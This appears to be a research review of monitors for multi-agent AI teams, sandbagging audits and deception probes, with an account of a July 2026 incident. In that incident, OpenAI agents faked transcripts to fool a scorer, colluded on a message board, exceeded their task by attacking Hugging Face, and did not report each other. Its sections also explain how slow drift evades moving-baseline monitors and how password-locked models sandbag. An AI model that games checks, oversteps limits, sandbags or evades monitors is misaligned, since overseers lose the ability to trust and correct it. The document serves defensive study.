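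In one test, a chain of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered commonsense questions. Without a defence, the attack success rate rose from 29% in the first round to 46% three rounds later. With the G-Safeguard monitor, the rate ended at 27.5%, so the monitor stopped the attack from spreading but hardly reduced the success rate below its starting level.

### Detectors that need no examples of attacks

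Labelled attacks are hard to collect, and a detector trained on one type may miss another. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a detector trained only on normal conversations. It describes each agent with three embeddings, one for the agent's own message, one averaged over its neighbours' messages and one averaged over the whole team's. To simulate corrupted agents, the researchers added random noise to normal embeddings. They then trained a small neural network to place normal agents close together and the simulated corrupted ones far away. An agent's anomaly score rises as its average similarity to the rest of the team falls, which makes BlindGuard a direct peer-deviation monitor.

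G-Safeguard performed worse on a type of attack it had not been trained on. When it was trained on misleading instructions and tested on false memories, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.64, depending on the shape of the team, compared with about 0.95 when it was trained on false memories. BlindGuard scored between 0.73 and 0.79.

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also uses no labels, but it takes the conversation's history into account. Its graph has a separate node for each agent in each round. A neural network compresses the graph, then tries to reconstruct the messages and links from the compressed version. It reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests something unusual. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the largest error and continues training as the next round comes in.

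Most of GUARDIAN's tests used four agents, one of them corrupted. The detection rate averaged above 80% and peaked at 95%, whereas picking an agent at random would be right 25% of the time. In one conversation about a maths problem, GUARDIAN removed the corrupted agent after the first round and, after the second, an honest agent that had made something up. The remaining two agreed on the right answer.

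*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu et al., 2025) presents XG-Guard, which measures how far each agent is from the theme of the conversation. The theme is the average of all the agents' embeddings, so it changes with the topic. XG-Guard compares both whole messages and individual words with the theme, because averaging over a long message can hide a few suspicious words. It trains on normal conversations, learning to match each agent to the theme of its own conversation rather than that of a different conversation.

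The word scores also help an operator understand a flag. In one example, XG-Guard highlighted "find the personal details", though it sometimes highlighted punctuation too.

Pan and colleagues tested three of these detectors on teams in four shapes: a chain, a tree, a star and a random network. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four shapes.

| Attack | G-Safeguard (labelled attacks) | BlindGuard (no labels) | XG-Guard (no labels) |
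|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions, commonsense questions | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Misleading instructions, exam questions | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Misleading instructions, maths problems | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Hostile tool output | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| False memories, factual questions | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| False memories, commonsense questions | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

TAM, the fraud detector that flags nodes unlike their neighbours, scored between 0.44 and 0.71 in the same tests.

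Even nearly perfect detection didn't bring attack success close to zero. When the attack used misleading instructions on commonsense questions, the success rate after three rounds averaged 40% without a defence and 19% with G-Safeguard. Much of that 19% is probably ordinary mistakes, because the measure counts incorrect answers as well as malicious ones.

The detectors in these tests also didn't have to decide how many agents to flag. Every team had exactly three corrupted agents, and the detectors flagged the three with the highest scores. In a team with no corrupted agents, this rule would cut off three honest ones. An operator who doesn't know how many agents are corrupted has to choose a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show how many honest agents that threshold would flag.

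### Hostile messages that were easy to spot

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) point out in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that the corrupted agents in such tests were obvious outliers. They often wrote highly persuasive messages, while the honest agents exchanged short statements about the task, so a detector could score well by recognising writing style. Detectors that rely on embeddings become much less effective when hostile messages resemble honest ones.

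Adaptive tests of graph neural networks found the same weakness in defences that had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks. BlindGuard's training is another reason for doubt, because its artificial attackers differ from honest agents in random directions, whereas a mimic would deviate only slightly and where it best served its hidden aim.

### Reading activations instead of messages

A monitor can also examine an agent's activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it writes and that the model uses to choose the next word. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AcMAS, a detector that records the last layer's activations at the end of each response.

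From normal runs, AcMAS first calculates the average direction $\mu$ of these activations. If $h$ holds the activations for a new response, its score is

$$\delta = 1-\cos(h,\mu),$$

which is 0 when $h$ points in the same direction as $\mu$. AcMAS flags the agent if $\delta$ exceeds 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

Xu and colleagues tested it on attacks whose hostile content looked like ordinary input. They ran each attack on teams that worked in rounds and on asynchronous teams, in which each agent starts a task once the work it depends on is ready. The table shows the average F1 (the F-measure used in the FRAUDAR tests) over five tests.

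| Detector | Teams working in rounds | Asynchronous teams |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The paper's summary gives 0.94 against 0.72 for teams working in rounds, and 0.93 against 0.38 for asynchronous teams. It slightly overstates how much worse the graph-based detectors became, because the 0.72 is close to G-Safeguard's result alone, while the 0.38 matches the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard.

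Monitors that rely on a snapshot of the whole team after each round performed much worse on asynchronous teams. In these teams, some agents have answered several times and others not at all, so the graph of the team no longer resembles those in the training data. AcMAS scores each response separately and needs no snapshot.

Activations can help because a hostile input may change how a model processes a question even when the answer reads normally. They may also be harder to imitate, because an agent probably has less direct control over its activations than over its words, and an outside attacker usually can't see the activations. The F1 of 0.94 shows that activations can expose agents whose text looks ordinary. Xu and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, so it doesn't show whether detection still works when agents also try to disguise their activations.

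### What activation monitoring requires

AcMAS needs access to the model's internal numbers. Xu and colleagues used four models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A customer who uses a company's model over the internet normally sees only its text, so only the company could run such a monitor. AcMAS also needs a separate normal average for each model, and in every team tested, all the agents ran on the same model. The check adds about 0.2% to the time a model takes to respond.

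The normal average also depends on the task, so a change of task can cause false alarms. When Xu and colleagues calculated the average from commonsense questions and then gave the agents tasks that involved tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Its F1 of 0.49 was about what a detector would get by flagging every agent in a team where a third are corrupted. Adding 200 normal examples of the new task lowered the false-positive rate to 16%, and adding 300 lowered it to 7%. According to the paper, replacing the old average with a new one takes only 50 to 100 examples.

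Even on familiar tasks, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong when corrupted agents are rare. If one agent in a team of 80 were corrupted, and the monitor caught 95% of corrupted agents but also flagged 5% of honest ones, about 19% of its flags would be correct.

AcMAS reduces the harm from each mistake by correcting flagged agents instead of removing them. It shifts a flagged agent's activations towards the normal average, with a larger shift for a higher score, and has the agent answer again. This matters when agents have different jobs. In one test, five agents split the work: one identified names, one retrieved documents, one selected evidence, one reasoned from it and one wrote the answer. Removing flagged agents, as G-Safeguard does, reduced the share of tasks the team finished from 96% to 68%, while AcMAS kept it at 96%.

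Both monitors also improved the team's answers under attack. The team answered 62% of questions exactly right without an attack and 4% under attack. G-Safeguard raised the figure under attack to 36%, and AcMAS raised it to 62%.

### Agents that work together in secret

AcMAS scores one agent at a time, which may not be enough if two agents collude. *Detecting collusion through multi agent interpretability* notes that agents can hide information in natural-sounding text, which defeats monitors that read their messages. The paper argues that a monitor with access to the agents' activations should combine signals from several agents, because collusion is a relationship between agents and may not be visible in any one of them.

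For example, suppose a measurement of each agent's activations stays within the normal range, but two agents' measurements have a correlation of 0.9 over 25 messages. If honest agents' measurements are independent, a correlation that high would almost never appear by chance. A monitor that scored each agent separately would miss it.

Checking every pair of agents brings more false alarms. A team of ten agents has 45 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of a false flag and the pairs are roughly independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 36%. Honest agents that work on the same subtask may also have correlated activations, so the monitor would need a baseline for how correlated honest pairs usually are.

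### Peers, the past or a moving baseline

A monitor for agent teams can compare an agent with its peers at the same moment, with its own past behavior, or with a baseline that changes over time. The choice affects how far a corrupted agent can deviate without being detected.

Comparing agents with their current peers requires no history, and a change of topic affects all agents equally. But corrupted agents also influence the average against which every agent is compared. Suppose a team has five honest agents that share one embedding and three corrupted agents that share another, at a distance of 1. XG-Guard's theme, the average of all eight embeddings, is then 0.375 from the honest agents and 0.625 from the corrupted ones. If five of the eight agents are corrupted, these distances swap, and the honest agents look more suspicious.

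Peers are also a poor standard when every agent has a different job. A document searcher and a reviewer write differently even if both are honest, and a team may have only one of each. This problem did not arise in GUARDIAN's tests because all the agents had the same role.

Comparing an agent with its own past behaviour solves the problem of agents having different jobs, since a searcher's work is compared only with its earlier searches. However, this gives an agent an incentive to behave well at first. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses sleeper agents, which build up trust through normal behaviour and misbehave only when a trigger appears. It proposes a graph in which the trust between agents changes over time.

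A simple average over the whole record would do badly at detecting a sleeper. If an agent behaves normally 99 times and then deviates by 3 standard deviations, the average over all 100 responses moves by only 0.03 standard deviations. That is less than a third of the average's own standard error, while the last response alone is a clear outlier. Averaging over a long record helps detect small, constant deviations, but a monitor also has to check each response separately.

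Using earlier rounds to monitor agents can also make the team less accurate. Zhou and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with a version that used only the current round, on maths problems where agents spread each other's errors. Including earlier rounds raised the team's accuracy from 49% to 56% with four agents, but lowered it from 53% to 46% with seven.

Honest agents' behaviour also changes as their tasks change. Factories handle a similar problem with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves a band around the expected value. If the expected value is updated from recent measurements, normal drift doesn't trigger the alarm, but a corrupted agent can also avoid it by changing its behaviour gradually, so that the band shifts too.

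How much this allows depends on how quickly the baseline updates. Suppose the new baseline is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the agent's latest score, and the alarm sounds when the agent is more than 3 standard deviations from the baseline. If the agent raises its score by $d$ every round, the gap between its score and the baseline settles at $d/0.3$. Ignoring noise, the agent can therefore raise its score by 0.9 standard deviations per round indefinitely without triggering the alarm, for a total of 18 standard deviations after 20 rounds. If the latest score has a weight of 5% instead of 30%, the agent can raise its score by only 0.15 standard deviations per round, but honest agents that change tasks will trigger more alarms.

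Updating the baseline from the whole team largely closes this gap. If nine honest agents stay at 0 and one corrupted agent drifts, the corrupted agent can pull the shared baseline only a tenth of the way towards itself. It triggers the alarm once it has drifted more than about 3.3 standard deviations in total, however slowly.

AcMAS uses a shared baseline of this kind for teams that work in rounds. It updates the baseline by combining 70% of the old average with 30% from agents it has just judged normal. Without these updates, its F1 in one test fell from 0.95 to 0.87. AcMAS depends less on an honest majority because its baseline starts from clean runs. Its F1 stayed above 0.90 with half of the agents corrupted.

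### Supervisors outside the team

An outside supervisor can compare an agent's behavior with its assigned role instead of with its peers' behavior. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a team as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as links. A separate language model checks this graph for violations of security rules, such as an agent calling a tool that its role doesn't allow. The model can raise an alert or rewrite a message. An agent that makes a forbidden call would stand out even if all its peers made the same call. The paper tests the system in two case studies, an email assistant and Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent team, so its detection and false-positive rates on larger samples are unknown.

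Supervisors can also limit the damage by ignoring some contributions. In *Among Us* (2026), outside supervisors masked bad contributors to groups of cooperating models and recovered 95% of the original performance. The 95% is a share of the original performance, not of the performance lost. If a team's score falls from 80 to 70 and then recovers to 76, it is back to 95% of its original performance but has regained only 60% of what it lost.

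Most of the detectors above act after an agent has sent its message, which is too late if the agent has already leaked private data through a tool. SAIGuard, from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), checks each message before delivery. It uses a GNN to estimate how the message would affect the recipient and the rest of the team, and compares the estimate with normal runs. If the estimate looks unusual, SAIGuard blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it.

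In a pilot study with six agents, a hostile tool output changed each agent's measured state by at most 3%, but changed the team's combined state by 52%. This suggests that a monitor that looks only at individual agents could miss an attack. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how the states are combined. If the combined state is a plain average, changes of at most 3% can move it by 52% only when the six states nearly cancel each other out.

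A supervisor can also question the agents. *The Adaptive Interrogator* (2026) describes a judge agent that develops questions meant to provoke corrupted agents into revealing themselves without alerting them. The judge detected up to 100% of corrupted agents in some configurations, with very few false positives in honest teams. Questioning could help against mimicry because an agent that has learned to copy its peers' usual messages may not know how they would answer a new question.

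### Agents that were told to misbehave

In most of these experiments, the researchers corrupted an agent by giving it hostile instructions or false information, rather than studying one that had developed a hidden aim on its own. *The Adaptive Interrogator* comes somewhat closer to that second case because its targets are models with hidden behaviour, but someone deliberately planted that behaviour too.

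Other researchers study agents that cause harm without any hostile instruction. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva describe a game in which each agent holds part of the information and any agent can end the game by giving a final answer. An agent that does so while uncertain can make the team fail. Such an agent is mistaken and has no reason to hide, so catching it is little evidence about whether a monitor can catch a corrupted agent that imitates honest peers.

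Planted instructions may make detection easier. When an agent has hostile text in its prompt or memory, its activations may differ from normal partly because it is processing that text. An agent that acquired a hostile aim during training would have no such text to process, so AcMAS might find much less to detect. Deception probes, which look for signs of lying in a single model's activations, may have the same limitation.

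Training could also leave a team with no honest peers. Many teams consist of several copies of one model with different prompts. If training gave that model a hidden aim, every copy would have it, and comparing the copies would show nothing unusual. AcMAS would have the same problem, because the runs that define its normal average would come from the same model.

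## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, hundreds of copies of one OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no human had told them to. Most of the agents in contact with each other took part. Peer comparison works badly in that situation because it needs an honest majority.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of the tasks were probably impossible.

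On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in an internal service it shared with other agents. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board by July 13.

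Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the automatic scorer would also read the transcript of each agent's work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't read the transcripts, and the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night.

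The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Some agents got into its servers on July 11, and about 700 agents joined in. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment on July 12, and the investigators couldn't determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the attack the next day.

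### Where the figures come from

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. Their figure of 1,200 agents comes from a search for the message board's name, which matched 1,196 transcripts. To check that the search had missed few transcripts, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They traced 93 to the exact action and nearly all the rest to a likely author.

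The figure of 700 is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, read every transcript and marked the agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for example by searching the internet for leaked passwords. So some of the 700 may have played only a small part.

Wijk and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives:

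| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Understanding the scorer was classified as the main motive in about 60 of the 100 cases, but the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

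### A thought experiment with a peer monitor

Neither OpenAI nor the investigators mention a peer-deviation monitor, so how one would have performed is a thought experiment. Suppose a monitor records only whether each agent took part in the attack, as 1 or 0. If a share $p$ of the peer group took part, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The distances from the mean, in standard deviations, are then

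$$\text{participant: }\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \text{abstainer: }\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The smaller group is always farther from the mean. Which group that is depends on whom the monitor counts as peers:

| Peer group | Share that took part | Participant's distance | Abstainer's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents taking the test, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| The 1,200 agents on the message board | 58% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
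| The 533 agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 90% | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Most of the 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. A monitor that always flags the agents with the highest scores would therefore flag the abstainers, while one with a threshold of 2.33 would flag nobody. Of the 533 agents already on the board, more than 90% joined, so even a fairly strict monitor would flag the abstainers and pass the attackers.

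Some of the agents that didn't take part had refused on ethical grounds. One reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical" and concluded, "We won't." A monitor that cut off the agents it flagged would have removed this agent and kept the attackers. Roughly 500 agents on the board didn't take part, but many of them may have stopped running before the attack began.

A monitor that compared each agent with everyone taking the test would have caught the attackers easily, but designers usually try to choose peers in similar circumstances, as the card-fraud monitor did, and that would have made detection harder here. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board if they could reason for longer.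 Matching agents by task difficulty and reasoning time could therefore have made the attackers a majority of their peer group, even though they were a small minority of all agents.

### Comparing agents with clean runs or with a rule

A monitor could instead compare agents with earlier runs in which almost no agents misbehaved. If one agent in 1,000 had attacked an outside company in those runs, an agent that joined the current attack would be about 32 standard deviations from the earlier mean, no matter how many of its peers also joined.

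Clean runs for a baseline are hard to find. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and in late June some of them took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. In a baseline from June, message boards would have looked fairly normal. A baseline from before May would be cleaner, but it would come from earlier versions of the models working on other tasks, and honest agents might look unusual compared with it. AcMAS, the activation monitor, flagged every honest agent when its baseline came from a different kind of task.

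Updating the baseline during the attack would have been worse. On July 11, the share of the board's agents that had taken part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. Suppose a monitor's baseline starts at 20%, and each update sets it to 70% of the old baseline plus 30% of the current share. If the current share jumps to 90%, the baseline reaches 41% after one update and 56% after two, so attacking Hugging Face would then count as typical.

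A fixed rule about permitted actions doesn't depend on what other agents do. For ExploitGym, the rule could allow an agent to attack only its assigned target and forbid it from contacting other agents. The rule has to name the target because the test requires hacking, so a general ban on hacking would flag every agent. Unlike a peer comparison, a fixed rule covers only the actions its author thought of.

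OpenAI later tried two monitors that check each agent's conduct directly. In preliminary tests on transcripts from the incident, a model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Neither monitor ran during the evaluation, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rates for them.

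Earlier detection might not have been enough, because staff also have to act on an alert. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity by agents taking the same test. The responders traced it to the test and to an earlier message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run.

### Copies share their faults

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same unreleased research model. Copies of one model are a poor baseline for normal behaviour because they usually share the same faults.

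Suppose ten agents each misbehave in 10% of situations. If they do so independently, the chance that six or more misbehave at once is about 1 in 7,000, so a misbehaving agent almost always stands out. If they are copies and the same situations trigger the fault in each, all ten misbehave together in 10% of situations. Each agent misbehaves as often as before, but the monitor never finds one that differs from the others.

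Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. If the behaviour of any two agents has a correlation of $\rho$, the average over $n$ agents is only as informative as the average over

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,200 agents are worth about ten.

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues measured this correlation, but they did find copies having the same idea separately. Two agents set up message boards about five hours apart, and the second didn't know about the first. Two others introduced personal mailboxes, also about five hours apart and apparently independently.

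GPT-5.6 Sol was also taking the test, which allows a rough comparison between models. Of the 1,196 transcripts from the message board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from Sol. If Sol supplied 5% of the 700 attackers, about 35 of its agents took part. That is 29% of its agents on the board, compared with 62% for the research model. This suggests that a different model would be a somewhat better witness. But the 5% is rounded, and the summary in Greenblatt (2026) gives it as a share of the activity, not of the agents. The two models may also have had different tasks and different amounts of time.

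GPT-5.6 Sol was not an independent witness either, since some of its agents joined the attack and both models come from the same company. Wijk and colleagues also found that it had trouble judging the attackers afterwards, often adopting the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy review the case, it suggested the first report might have overstated the problem, because the submission had been approved on the message board.

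### Communication spreads behaviour

Agents that read each other's messages can copy each other's behaviour, even if they would have acted differently alone. The jump from 20% to more than 90% on July 11 came after one agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers and another posted the method on the board. GPT-5.6 Sol examined 100 agents and found an assignment or a division of labour among the motives of only 25, so most seem to have joined without being ordered to.

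Some of the agents' reasoning directly shows their peers' influence. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it thought the next step would be unauthorised, but went ahead after a third agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

The agents also did not report each other. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, which could restrain them. For example, one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea after another agent objected. But most of the agents that gave approval were taking part in the attack themselves.

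The incident can't show how much of the misbehaviour came from shared faults and how much from communication, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and all of them used the board. An experiment could separate the two by giving copies the same impossible tasks, first alone and then with access to each other's messages. The share that misbehaved alone would measure the shared fault, and any increase once they had access to the messages would measure the effect of communication.

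### Faked transcripts

So many other agents were misbehaving that the attackers looked normal within the message board without imitating honest agents. The investigators also found few attempts to deceive humans, so the incident is weak evidence about scheming.

The agents came closest to mimicry in their plans for the scorer. They wanted their transcripts to look like those of honest agents that had captured the flag in the intended way. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked command results. The fakes that the investigators noticed were all small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

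This imitation had drawbacks. Some agents apparently crashed their own runs while testing ways to fake results. An agent's past was also harder to fake than its current behaviour, because an agent that had already seen the flag couldn't erase the record of it from its transcript. The agents called this being "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task.

The agents imitated only what they thought the scorer would check. They didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, in which they often discussed the cheating openly, and at least one wondered whether anybody was recording it.

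## Tests for scheming and hidden ability in language models

A scheming model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. It would be harder to catch than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It might also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability, for example so that a safety test underestimates how dangerous it is.

A seller of fake reviews has to post every review it sells, so each sale leaves evidence. A scheming model, however, can work honestly in every test and ordinary task until it gets an opportunity worth taking, and it may need to succeed only once.

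### Waiting for an opportunity

As long as a corrupted model's observed behaviour is identical to that of its honest peers, the total variation distance between the two behaviours is zero, and more observation of the same kind doesn't help. A longer record can expose a model that deviates slightly but steadily, but not one that is still waiting to deviate.

Suppose monitors see a model at work $n$ times, and each time there is a chance $q$ that an opportunity comes up and the model takes it. If it otherwise behaves exactly like its peers, the total variation distance over the whole record is at most

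$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 1 in 100,000, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 9.5 percentage points, even after 10,000 observations. If the model recognises tests and never takes an opportunity to misbehave during them, $q$ is zero during testing, and no number of tests will expose it.

A clean test record is weak evidence about how a model behaves in rare situations. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its developers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.3% of situations like those tests, but they learn nothing about situations the tests leave out.

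Researchers have tried to get around this imitation by looking beyond a model's ordinary behaviour. They read a suspect model's activations, change what it believes its graders reward, or train it to do its best.

### Auditing games for sandbagging

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could be released with too few safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could catch such a model. Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

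A red team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The red team used password-locking, which trains a model to perform badly unless a particular string or format appears in its prompt. The model performs well when given the password, which proves that it still has the ability.

Both sandbaggers started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and learned to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One, Cedar, learned to match the small model's full set of probabilities for each next word, and imitated it on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, imitated it only on hacking exercises. The blue team had the same small model as a trusted reference, so Cedar was imitating the peer they would compare it with.

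The red team also gave some models odd behaviors to make honest ones look suspicious. The table shows the blue team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging. In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
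| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises, with double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small reference model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team's answer counted as correct if it gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or an honest model at most 50%. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet these thresholds. After 160 person-hours, it was right only about Oak. It had wrongly accused all three honest models and named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit for release. After another 80 person-hours, it was right about Cedar and Maple. An auditor who accused no models would have been right about the three honest ones.

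Yew was the reference model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. A monitor that only measured distance from the reference model would have cleared Yew, but it would probably have cleared Cedar too.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the kind of mistakes a weak model makes, while honest models made many strange ones. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts thought the model's score of 49.9% on hard science questions might be an attempt to look neither weak nor strong. The blue team also looked for prompts that suddenly raised a model's score, but this failed too because honest models often improved as much as Cedar did, sometimes in response to prompts unrelated to the task.

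In an earlier practice game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused no honest models. The honest models in that game had no distracting habits, and the sandbagger it caught had learned from examples written by a model told to underperform, so some of its errors looked deliberate. As in the tests of graph neural networks, the method worked against crude opponents but failed against opponents that had a reason to look normal.

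### One correct demonstration

Training was the most effective method. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task correctly, then measured how much the suspect's accuracy on similar tasks improved. This always raised Cedar's performance above the level that the password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to try this on hacking exercises, but the researchers found after the game that it would also have exposed Oak, whose score on those exercises rose by about 35 percentage points.

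But honest models can improve too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. A rule that flagged any gain of 10 points would have flagged both. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

Three honest models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate. Even if the blue team had wrongly accused none of them, the true rate could have been as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

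An auditor also has to choose the right task to demonstrate. When Cedar saw a correct answer to a science question, its score rose by 17 points on hacking and 41 on noughts and crosses. But training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its score on hacking exercises, which is partly why the blue team wrongly cleared it. If a model hides a single ability, that ability therefore stays hidden unless somebody trains the model on it.

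Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training mainly for removing sandbagging, because a false positive then does little harm. If an honest model improves, the auditors get a better estimate of what it can do. They warn that training may reveal hidden abilities more easily in password-locked models than in a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but such a model might perform so badly that it produces no good attempts to reinforce.

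### How a deception probe works

A deception probe checks a model's activations for signs of dishonesty, which it learns from examples of honest and dishonest states. AcMAS, the monitor for agent teams, instead compared activations with an average from normal runs.

Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, published an influential version in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build one. The researchers first tell a model "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and have it process a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They then repeat this with the word "deceptive" in place of "honest". For each piece of text, they record the activations $h$ at one layer and fit a weight $w$ for every number in $h$, so that the score

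$$s=w\cdot h+b$$

is high under the deceptive prompt and low under the honest one.

The model processes the same fact both times, so the probe can't learn from the fact's wording. The researchers also leave out the last few pieces of text because they would reveal whether the finished statement is true. The remaining difference comes mostly from the instruction to deceive.

A model can match its peers' words without matching their activations, because many different activations can lead to the same words. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of activations in honest and scheming models, and let $f$ be the process that turns activations into text. It is a general fact about probability that

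$$TV(f(P),f(Q))\le TV(P,Q).$$

Perfect mimicry in text makes the left side zero, but the right side can be anything from 0 to 1. The inequality doesn't guarantee that a difference exists, or that a probe trained on simple facts will detect it.

Cedar is an encouraging example. Its transcripts revealed nothing, but the probes in the auditing game generally gave it higher scores than the small model it imitated, and higher than it received when the password was present. Cedar therefore matched the small model more closely in its text than in its activations.

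The same probes failed on Oak, and double negatives alone could raise their scores. The probes also made Maple look deceptive, but only because the blue team had measured its normal score on a small set of conversations. The effect disappeared with a larger, more varied set. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, so it missed its best evidence against Cedar.

The red team could choose habits it thought would confuse a probe, but the rules forbade training models directly against one. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training hid the signal. A developer who penalises a model whenever a probe's score is high therefore risks teaching the model to evade the probe.

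### Probes and other kinds of lie

Apollo's probe did well in its first tests. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets that included sandbagging and concealed insider trading. If honest and deceptive scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch a little over half of the deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%.

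Later results varied much more. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same prompts on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested it on ten datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.69. It reached 0.98 on a game in which the model had instructions to lie, but only 0.52 on sandbagging. On one set of lies told under pressure, it scored 0.37, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

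They then tried 57 other pairs of prompts, some aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe raised the average only to 0.72. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.80, but they chose them after seeing the results, which a real monitor couldn't do.

Probes trained on labelled examples of the same kind of lie scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain enough information to separate these lies from honest answers. Finding the right direction in advance is difficult, however, and nobody has a labelled collection of a capable schemer's lies to train on. The probes have also mistaken fiction and role-play for deception.

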